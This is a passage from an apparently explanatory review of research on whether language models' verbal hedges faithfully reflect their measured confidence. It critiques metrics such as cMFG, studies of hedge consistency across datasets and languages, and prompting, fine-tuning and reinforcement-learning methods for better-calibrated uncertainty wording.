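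Without the cut-off, stated confidence averaged 0.6 points below measured confidence, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. This is much closer agreement than other studies suggest. However, the researchers seem to have recalibrated the stated scores before the comparison, adjusting them to match how often the answers were right. Recalibration can remove a general tendency to overstate confidence, but chat users see the unadjusted scores.

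### One minus the average gap

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the usual score for comparing a model's wording with its measured confidence. If a response makes $n$ claims, and claim $i$ has decisiveness $d_i$ and measured confidence $c_i$, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

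A model might write, "The bridge is in Shropshire. It likely opened in 1931." The first claim has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1. The model repeats it in 95% of new answers, so its measured confidence is 0.95. The second claim has a decisiveness of 0.70 and a measured confidence of 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.075, so the response's faithfulness is 1 − 0.075, or 0.925. The score falls when a model hedges a claim it always repeats or plainly states a claim it often contradicts.

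Averaging this score over a whole test can make a model look more faithful than it is. If a model never hedges, every claim has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average measured confidence. Such a model would score 0.9 if it gave the same answer 90% of the time. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of measured confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results to get conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.15 in the next and 0.95 in the highest, for a cMFG of about 0.5.

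They tested three sizes of Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two sets of factual questions. For each answer, they drew 20 more and used Gemini Ultra to identify which ones contradicted it. When the prompt only asked for a one-sentence answer, none of the models hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, a question set covering many obscure people and works. This was the highest score in the study. Adding four worked examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's score on the same questions from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

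Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. This is right for a model that never hedges, but other uninformative habits score higher. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness $d$, and its measured confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its score is

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| What the model does with every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
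|---|---|---|
| States it plainly | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Adds "highly likely" | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Adds "likely" | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Calls the chances about even | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Picks a decisiveness at random | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

A model that put "likely" in every answer would score 0.71, slightly more than any model in the experiment, although users couldn't tell from the word which answers to trust. The paper also gives 0.5 for a random level of decisiveness, but that holds only if the model picks between the two extremes. A score close to 0.5 therefore mostly shows that a model rarely hedges, and a score of 0.7 doesn't show that it hedges more when it is less confident.

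Comparing individual answers gives better evidence. For two of their best combinations of model and prompt, Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against measured confidence and found only a weak correlation. The models sometimes hedged answers that they always repeated and plainly stated answers that they often contradicted.

Yona and colleagues (2026) put the typical cMFG score of current models at 0.5 to 0.7, though they add no new measurements. A model that hedges every answer in the same way can score as high as 0.7, so researchers should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

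Decisiveness is also hard to measure accurately. Yona and colleagues checked their automatic judge against Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of probability phrases and found good agreement. But on the more varied sentences that Tao and colleagues collected, GPT-5 with a similar decisiveness prompt typically differed from the average human rating by about 17 points. An error that large can make the hedging in a single answer appear to match the model's confidence when it doesn't, or appear not to match when it does.

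### A test that lets models have their own meanings

A model could also get a low faithfulness score if it uses hedges consistently but with meanings that differ from the usual ones. Liu and Cohan looked for this pattern in 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

They gave the models questions from 11 datasets, covering topics such as obscure facts, school science and logical inference, and told them to hedge precisely, with no more than one hedge per sentence. For each sentence, they drew 20 more answers to the same question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each was consistent with the sentence. An inconsistent answer lowered the measured confidence, and one that didn't settle the matter lowered it by half as much. A hedge's value for a model and dataset is the average measured confidence of the sentences that contain it. This value doesn't depend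 on how people read the hedge, so it would show whether a model used hedges consistently, even if it used them differently from people.

The paper gives values for six hedges used by Qwen3-32B. The table shows five of them on four of the datasets.

| Hedge | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard trivia) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
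| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The hedges rank roughly as an English speaker would expect, with "possibly" at or near the bottom in each column. But measured confidence depends more on the dataset than on the word. It is much higher for "possibly" in a science answer (0.86) than for "probably" in a trivia answer (0.58). A table that converts this model's hedges to probabilities would need a separate column for each subject, and a user who asks a mixture of questions wouldn't know which column to use.

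Liu and Cohan tested this in all 13 models by computing each hedge's value on one part of a dataset and checking how far individual sentences in another part were from that value. They repeated the check with values from a different dataset. The last three columns of the next table show how well a model separates its hedges and whether it keeps them in the same order.

| Model | Error within a dataset | Error across datasets | Spread of values | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged answers |
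|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Across all 13 models, the error was 8 to 16 points within a dataset and 12 to 29 points across datasets. Every model did worse across datasets, and GPT-5's error more than doubled.

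The small within-dataset errors don't show that the hedges are informative. If a model repeats nearly all its science answers, its measured confidence is close to 1 whatever hedge it uses, so a prediction that ignored the hedge would also have a small error. A fairer test would measure how much using the hedge reduces the error compared with always predicting the dataset's average confidence, but Liu and Cohan don't report this.

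The spread is the standard deviation of a model's hedge values within a dataset, divided by their average. For Qwen3-32B it is 0.17, so if its hedges averaged 70%, they would typically be about 12 percentage points from that average. Across the 13 models, the spread ranges from 0.08 to 0.29. The paper's text gives the range as 0.17 to 0.29, but that leaves out three models in its results table. For comparison, people's and models' ratings of the 11 expressions in Petridis and colleagues' study cover nearly the whole scale from 0 to 100.

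Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to use different hedges for different levels of confidence. They argue that a lack of unsure answers doesn't explain the narrow spread in confidence between hedges, because measured confidence within each task generally ran from 0 to 1. But that range depends only on the highest and lowest values. If 95% of a model's answers have a measured confidence near 1, most of its hedges will have high values even if it uses them sensibly. The argument would be stronger if it used the whole distribution.

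### How unhedged answers inflate the agreement

The rank agreement in the table is the correlation between the order of a model's hedges on one dataset and their order on another, averaged over pairs of datasets. It is high for most models, with a median of 0.77, but it overstates how consistently most of them order their hedges because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as a hedge. When they removed it, the agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models, and the median dropped to 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.86 to 0.39 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03.

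A single extra item can have this effect because models use only a few hedges often enough to compare. Suppose a model uses four hedges on two datasets, and their orders are unrelated:

$$\text{first dataset: } 1, 2, 3, 4 \qquad \text{second dataset: } 2, 4, 1, 3$$

The rank correlation is 0. If we add "no hedge" at the top of both lists, it rises to 0.5, even though the two orderings of the four hedges are still unrelated. Much of the original agreement therefore shows only that models are more consistent when they don't hedge than when they do. Users can still treat any hedge as a reason to check the answer, but the agreement doesn't support reading "probably" as more reliable than "possibly".

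A model's unhedged answers can have lower measured confidence than its hedged ones. On the school science questions, GPT-5's plain statements had an average measured confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for its answers with "most likely". For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, the order of hedges by confidence stayed much the same across datasets, even when unhedged answers were excluded. These two models may use hedges more consistently, but the confidence each hedge corresponds to can change a lot even when the order doesn't, as Llama's error of 21 points across datasets shows.

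Liu and Cohan's confidence measure has a further problem. Their judge receives the whole sentence, hedge included, whereas Yona and colleagues extract the bare claim before looking for contradictions. In one of Liu and Cohan's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", and the sentence got a measured confidence of 1.00. The model may always name Belgrade, but the score could also mean that none of its other answers conflicted with being uncertain about it.

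A weak claim is harder to contradict than a strong one, since "it may have been 1931" is compatible with "it was probably 1932". If the judge took sentences literally, weak hedges would get values that are too high, and the spread would look narrower than it is. The researchers found that the judge matched human labels 98% of the time, but the human labellers had the same instructions, so this check wouldn't reveal the problem. Repeating the analysis with the hedges removed would show how much of the narrow spread remains.

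Liu and Cohan tried telling models that they are good at sensing their own confidence, with a prompt adapted from *MetaFaith* (2025), a method for making hedges more faithful to human readers. The spread between their hedges became narrower in all four models tested.

### How often each hedge comes with a right answer

Liu, Zong and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test that used accuracy instead of measured confidence. They gave seven models questions from seven datasets, including maths problems, medical exams and legal cases, and calculated how often answers containing each hedge were correct. They then used these rates as confidence scores for new questions.

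| Source of the confidence score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Hedges, with values from the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| Hedges, with values from a different dataset | 17.7 points |
| Percentages stated by the model | 16.6 points |

With values from the same dataset, hedges had a lower error than percentages for six of the seven models. GPT-4o was the exception, with an error of 8.6 points for hedges and 7.6 for percentages. With values from a different dataset, hedges had a higher error than percentages for most models.

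The comparison within a dataset favours the hedges, because the researchers fitted each hedge's value to answers from that dataset but used the stated percentages unadjusted. Suppose a model always writes "I'm fairly sure", always states 95%, and is right 70% of the time. The fitted value of "I'm fairly sure" is 70%, which will be close to the model's accuracy on new questions, while the stated percentage will be about 25 points too high. Yet neither the phrase nor the percentage helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because the model gives both with every answer. If the researchers had also fitted a value to each percentage, the hedges' advantage might have disappeared.

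The order of the hedges was even less stable than in Liu and Cohan's study, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 between datasets. The correlation was still 0.21 when Liu, Zong and colleagues kept only hedges that appeared at least 100 times, so rare hedges don't explain the instability. More accurate models tended to keep a more consistent order, though this is a rough pattern based on only seven models.

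They also criticise the models because only four of 49 combinations of model and dataset included a hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. This seems unfair, because most of the questions offered a few options to choose from. Picking randomly between "yes" and "no" is right half the time, so a model that gives its best answer and calls it a guess should be right about 50% of the time on such questions, however unsure it is. For a hedge's accuracy to fall below 10%, the model would have to choose answers that are worse than random guesses.

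### Four signals in seven languages

The experiments described so far were all in English. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. They gave 23 versions of openly available models, with up to 32 billion parameters, 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language. For each question, they recorded the probabilities the model computed for the four options, how often it chose the same option in ten attempts, the confidence it stated as a percentage, and the hedge it wrote.

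The option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated attempts, hedges and then percentages. Asking a model to put its uncertainty into words worsened the calibration of the option probabilities. Their error rose from 0.11 when the model only had to choose an option to 0.28 when it wrote a hedged answer after seeing five examples. So the instruction to hedge may change what the model computes as well as how it phrases the result.

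Some models stated less than 25% confidence in the option they had chosen. If they chose the most probable of four options, their confidence should have been at least 25%, because four probabilities below 25% can't add up to 100%. The models also favoured multiples of five such as 25, 50 and 75. People round in the same way, so this alone isn't a sign of a poor estimate.

How the signals rank depends on the type of question. When Terranova and colleagues had some of the mid-sized models answer freely, without answer options, hedges had an error of 0.49 and token probabilities 0.54. In free text, token probabilities also depend on how the answer is worded. Both errors are very large, so neither signal would be safe to use without further adjustment.

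To score the hedges, the researchers asked ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence each sentence could express, and kept the answers of seven to ten of them. English sentences got an average range of 39 to 61%, Italian ones 47 to 69% and Japanese ones 34 to 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least confident sentences, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. But GPT-5 mini wrote the sentences in each language, so these differences may partly reflect its wording rather than how people read hedges.

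Models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French wasn't significant. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, but language still affected calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is another reason not to reuse a table of English hedges in other languages.

### Is agreement between samples a fair measure of confidence?

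Faithfulness scores equate a model's confidence with how often it repeats an answer. One advantage is that this gives hedges a definite meaning. As Yona and colleagues put it in 2026, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Models should also be able to match their hedges to this measure, since everything that determines how often a model repeats an answer is inside the model.

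Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also some evidence that they are correct. Yona and colleagues cite a study in which a measure based on repeated answers scored right answers higher than wrong ones 79% of the time, on average, across 30 combinations of model and task. This is well above chance but far from perfect, partly because models also repeat some of their mistakes.

Whether agreement among a model's repeated answers captures how sure it "really" is depends partly on how developers trained it. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that models have well-calibrated probabilities after their initial training on text, and that later training to follow instructions makes them put more probability on their top answer. Terranova and colleagues found the same pattern, with instruction training making repeated answers a worse guide to the exact probability of being right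 but a better guide to which answers were right. If a model gives one answer every time but its earlier version alternated between two, it is unclear which version's confidence a hedge should match.

The result also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 60% and 1932 a probability of 40%, each as a single token. At a temperature of $T$, the chance that it writes 1931 is

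$$\frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

At the standard temperature of 1, the measured confidence is 60%. At 0.5 it is 69%, and as $T$ approaches zero it approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature can raise measured confidence by up to 40 points without giving the model any new information about the bridge, so a hedge that was faithful at a higher temperature is too weak at a lower one. Liu and Cohan reasonably used a temperature of 1 for most models, but a chatbot's developers may choose a different one.

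Small samples add noise. If a model would repeat an answer 60% of the time in the long run, the share in 20 samples will typically be about 9 points away from 60%, so a perfectly faithful hedge would get an average faithfulness of about 0.91 instead of 1. This noise could account for a good part of the 8 to 16 points by which sentences differed from their hedge's usual value in Liu and Cohan's study. It can't explain why the errors grew when Liu and Cohan used values from another dataset, since the number of samples was the same.

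Answers can also vary for reasons other than uncertainty. Liu and Cohan's version of PopQA includes questions about people's occupations, and a model that has learned that someone was both an actor and a director might give either answer. If the judge treats the two answers as inconsistent, the model's measured confidence will be too low. Yona and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out questions with more than one correct answer, but users often ask such questions.

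Reasoning may make a larger difference than any of these details. Liu and Cohan turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and used the lowest setting where they couldn't. When Tao and colleagues let GPT-5 reason for about 1,000 tokens before answering, its hedges became substantially better calibrated than with no reasoning. A model that has compared possible answers in writing, such as 1931 and 1932, can base its hedge on that comparison. Many people now use models that reason by default, so results from models that answer immediately may understate how well those models' hedges match their confidence.

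## Can models learn to hedge in words that readers interpret correctly?

A hedge that matches a model's confidence helps only if readers notice it and adjust their trust by roughly the right amount. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers do this with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers had computed from token probabilities.

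In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that three models wrote by default. The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People's estimates scored only about 0.6, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

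People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers picked questions spread across the models' confidence levels, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and participants had no way of knowing the set was so hard.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For every model, people's confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone). Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the hedges without regard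 to the model's confidence. The effect of length suggests that a long explanation after "I am not sure" may partly cancel the hedge.

To see what well-chosen hedges could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the hedge matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, when people answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate. They mostly adopted the model's answer, and when they changed it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is better, but it should help more when they can look things up. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy.

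A model's certainty can also have only a small effect on people's confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions after getting advice from an AI system. Their ratings were only about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high. It made no significant difference whether the system explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

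### Changing the table instead of the model

One way to handle a model's unusual hedges is to leave them unchanged and work out what probabilities they correspond to. Duan and colleagues did this with a method called VOCAL and found that GPT-4o's "very likely" corresponds to a much lower probability than people assign to the phrase.

They started with a table of the numeric values people gave to 115 expressions in earlier studies, with an average of 336 ratings per expression. Some of the values are odd. For example, "absolutely certain" has a lower value (0.92) than "certain" (0.96), probably because different groups of people rated them on different scales.

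If an answer contains several hedges, the method averages their values. In "I think it's very likely", "think" has a value of 0.49 and "very likely" 0.85, so the answer gets 0.67. Multiplying the two would give 0.42, while Kent would have ignored "I think" and used 0.85. Duan and colleagues chose averaging because earlier experiments suggest that listeners do something similar. But a long answer may hedge several different claims, and the average doesn't give the probability of any one claim.

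The human table worked moderately well, separating right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the table scored 0.41. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to come with more confident hedges than right ones. GPT-4o makes few mistakes on such problems, so the score may be imprecise. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.04.

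VOCAL replaces the human values with values fitted to the model's record. It takes answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong, and adjusts the values to minimise the average of

$$\text{loss} = -z \ln \bar{c} - (1-z)\ln(1-\bar{c})$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the hedges in an answer, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose "think" currently has a value of 0.5 and "very likely" 0.9. An answer with both hedges has $\bar{c} = 0.7$. If it is right, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If it is wrong, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and the program lowers both values.

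When an answer with two hedges is wrong, VOCAL lowers both hedges' values by the same amount, because the answer alone isn't enough to identify which one was misleading. Answers that contain only one of the hedges help separate the two values. For these answers, VOCAL in effect calculates how often the hedge accompanies a right answer. If "very likely" appears alone in ten answers and six are right, those answers pull its value towards 0.6.

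Rare hedges are a problem because a few answers can push their values to 0 or 1. VOCAL tries to prevent this by adding a penalty when similar phrases have different values:

$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}(c_i - c_j)^2$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the values of two hedges, $W_{ij}$ is how similar the hedges are, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to give hedges with similar meanings similar values, but the researchers measured similarity by shared three-item sequences. If these are sequences of letters, as they would have to be for one-word hedges, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of six sequences and have a similarity of 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would then pull the values of "likely" and "unlikely" together, but not those of "likely" and "probable".

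The penalty has little effect at the strength that worked best, $\gamma = 0.005$. If "likely" is 0.7 and "unlikely" is 0.2, the penalty is less than 0.002, far smaller than the loss from a single answer. This may be why the fitted values are still so erratic. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical exam questions, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" has a value of 0.008. "Not completely confident" is 0.003 on those questions but 0.760 on science questions.

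The fitted values raised GPT-4o's discrimination on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6, but reversing the human table, so that stronger hedges got lower scores, would have given 0.59. In six other comparisons, VOCAL scored between 0.57 and 0.72, and in five of them it beat two measures that need little computation and are based on token probabilities. Values fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others on the same science questions, with scores of 0.60 to 0.72.

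VOCAL changes how an observer decodes a hedge but leaves the model's wording unchanged. A user who asks GPT-4o a science question still sees "very likely" and interprets it as usual. The fitted value helps only if a program shows it to the user or replaces the hedge with a weaker one.

### Better hedging from a better prompt

The easiest way to change what a model writes is to change its instructions. *MetaFaith* uses one language model to write instructions for another. The most effective kind tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedges. *MetaFaith* tests these instructions on PopQA, the set of questions about often obscure people and works, and compares them with a simple request to hedge when uncertain. The scores measure faithfulness (cMFG), and the two right-hand columns show results for the better of two sets of prompts.

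| Model | Simple request | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Examples of hedges alone account for between half and three quarters of the gain, so much of the benefit may come from showing models which words they can use. A model could also score 0.75, as high as any in the table, by uninformatively saying that every answer had about an even chance of being right. The gains could therefore mean that models matched their hedges to their confidence, or just that they hedged more.

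In a separate test, people preferred responses written with MetaFaith prompts in 83% of comparisons with responses written after the simple request. This is good evidence that the MetaFaith responses seem more helpful and reliable. It doesn't show that people interpreted the hedges correctly, because a preference doesn't measure how likely they thought an answer was to be right.

The researchers also report that methods for aligning confidence with accuracy can damage faithfulness. Two of the three methods they tried gave cMFG scores between 0.10 and 0.29. But if a model's answers fill all ten confidence bands, the lowest possible score is 0.25, because a hedge can't be more than 50 points from a confidence of 50%. Scores as low as 0.10 must partly reflect empty bands, so they are poor evidence of harm. Some of the researchers have since replaced cMFG with a corrected version because the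 original depends too much on how a model's confidence is distributed.

### "It is impossible that" as a way to guess

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can teach a model to hedge without a special prompt. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built their examples from the model's own answers. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA and measured how often the others contradicted each one. They then added hedges from a fixed scale based on how people interpret such words, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for above 90%, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

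This training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 13B, an openly available model, to 0.78, from 0.58 when the model was simply asked to hedge. The gain carried over to two other sets of factual questions, where the model scored 0.76 and 0.77. The training answers didn't have to be marked right or wrong, because the method teaches the model to report its confidence, not to make that confidence more accurate.

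However, the resulting sentences can be very misleading. The scale assigns "impossible" to a confidence of 10% or less and "almost impossible" to 10–20%. On PopQA, 34% of the tuned model's answers used "impossible" and 20% used "almost impossible". When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model answered in one sample that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director, and in another that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell was.

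In ordinary English, "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1931" rules out 1931. The tuned model would write this when its answer is 1931 but it would rarely give that answer again if asked. "My best guess is 1931, but I'm probably wrong" would express the same low confidence and make clear that 1931 is the model's answer. The faithfulness score doesn't distinguish between the two sentences, since both correspond to a low probability. The accuracy score doesn't either, because it counts a response as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, even after "It is impossible that".

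Eikema and colleagues also tried a different set of hedges, including "doubtful", "maybe" and "good chance", and got a score of 0.80. They conclude that the method works with any reasonable choice of hedges. But they also gave the automatic judge examples of the new hedges with the matching values, so the result shows that a model can learn a scale, not that readers would interpret both scales correctly.

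### Rewarding a model for knowing how well it did

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try many answers and strengthening whatever led to the best ones. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, applied it to numeric confidence scores first and dealt with hedges afterwards. Their method has five steps:

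1. The model answers a question several times, with a confidence score after each sentence.
2. The training program estimates the measured confidence of each sentence and rewards answers whose scores are close to it. It also rewards correct answers, calibration and the right format.
3. The model predicts what share of the scores in each answer were close enough.
4. If an answer's scores were more faithful than average, the program strengthens its reward, and does so more if the model's prediction was accurate.
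5. After training, a second model rewrites the scores as hedges.

The fourth step is the new idea. The program computes

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

where $F$ is the share of scores that are close enough, and multiplies the answer's advantage in faithfulness over the group average by $1 + Z$. Suppose two answers are each 0.2 above average, and 90% of the scores in each are close enough. If the model predicted 90% for the first, $Z$ is 1 and the advantage grows to 0.40. If it predicted 40% for the second, $Z$ is 0.75 and the advantage grows to 0.35. The first answer therefore has slightly more influence on what the model learns.

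The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including maths problems and school science. They also tested the two earlier methods on the same models. The table gives the corrected faithfulness score, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
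| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Eikema and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without step 4 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, numeric scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method has by far the highest faithfulness. Both models trained on only one dataset but scored at least 0.80 on all of them. Prompting made both models slightly less accurate, and fine-tuning lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17 points. With MetaFaith prompts, the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61. The trained models' expressed confidence also followed their measured confidence at both low and high levels, which wouldn't happen if they hedged everything equally.

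The fourth step's contribution is less clear. Liu and colleagues report that it improves results by up to 63%, but that figure comes from Qwen3, where ordinary reinforcement learning transferred badly and scored as low as 0.20 on one dataset. The step improved Llama's results by 9%. Most of Llama's gain came from rewarding faithful scores directly.

In this method, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chooses the trained model's hedges from a list that matches hedges to scores. A developer can therefore change the list or the style for different audiences without repeating the training. People judged the results more natural than those of the earlier fine-tuning in 98% of comparisons and more helpful in 95%. The earlier fine-tuned model often calls its own answer impossible, which probably helps explain the preference.

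### Training on what readers conclude

These three methods match a model's words to a fixed scale or to the scores of an automatic judge. If the scale or the judge differs from real readers, a model can score as more faithful without becoming easier to interpret. In *MetaFaith*, the judge's scores for 300 short answers had a correlation of about 0.67 with human ratings of the hedges in them, up from 0.21 with an earlier version of the prompt. Even at 0.67, the judge and human raters can still differ considerably.

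A more accurate judge may not need to be a large model. Terranova and colleagues compared three programs that predict how people will read a hedged sentence. The best one looks up the most similar sentences that people have already rated. Its predictions were off by 7.5 points on average, compared with 18 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained for the task.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues had already tried training a model on the conclusions readers draw. The model writes a passage, and a simulated reader uses it to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question. Training rewards passages that lead to good estimates. They simulated the reader because collecting enough human estimates would be too expensive, but the trained model also improved the calibration of real people's estimates. The gains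 carried over to science questions, and the model's claims were well calibrated when it wrote biographies, which it hadn't been trained to do.

This approach is the most direct because the model is rewarded for a hedge only if it leads the simulated reader to a better estimate. It aims at calibration, not faithfulness, so the training needs questions with known answers. It also needs a realistic simulated reader. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more, and the model wouldn't learn to allow for this bias if the simulated reader lacked it.

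### Would a number beside the word help?

Even a well-chosen hedge is imprecise. The ranges Terranova and colleagues collected from native speakers averaged 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. A number beside the word would narrow the range. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, a range in brackets after the word helped readers much more than a link to a table did. A scale published on an AI company's website would probably help even less, since few users would see it.

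A published scale could still give developers a fixed target for training and testing, though each language would need its own. Eikema and colleagues suggest adapting hedges to individual users, which could work because people differ consistently in how they read these words. A chatbot could ask a user what "likely" and "unlikely" mean to them and choose its words accordingly.

Showing a number makes sense only if it is well calibrated. Without special training, models' stated percentages are often worse calibrated than their hedges, and adding a number, as in "likely (93%)", would make a poor estimate look precise. Training can fix much of this. Numeric scores were about as faithful as hedges in experiments by Eikema and colleagues (0.81 and 0.78) and by Liu and colleagues (0.84 and 0.82 for Llama). Liu and colleagues' method produces the score before the hedge, so a chatbot could easily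 show both.

But a faithful number reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, and users will take it as the chance that the answer is right. A developer who shows percentages to users should therefore adjust them to match how often the answers are correct. This is relatively easy on familiar kinds of questions. Duan and colleagues recalibrated seven confidence measures for GPT-4o, and the average calibration error of each fell below 6 points, including two that had started at 67.

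### What developers ask of their models

A model could avoid misleading people by refusing to answer when it is unsure, but it would also withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has a discrimination score of 0.71, a typical score for factual questions. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or about 28% if its score were 0.85. Hedging lets the user see those answers along with a warning.

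The written rules of the largest developers also favour hedging. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should think and behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and not to express more or less confidence than it has. These two requests roughly match the goals of calibration and faithfulness, which can conflict.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Neither company's document has a scale that ties hedges to probabilities in these versions, though both companies revise them.

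When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify. Suppose a right answer scores 2 points if confident and 1 if hedged, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 if hedged and −3 if confident. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, a confident answer scores $5p - 3$ on average and a hedged one $2p - 1$, so the model should drop the hedge when $p$ is above 67%. If a confident mistake loses 7 points instead of 3, as it might with medical advice, the cut-off rises to 86%. In both cases, the model should decline to answer when $p$ is below 50%. The ranking also treats all hedges alike, so a model scored by it has no reason to choose "probably" over "possibly".
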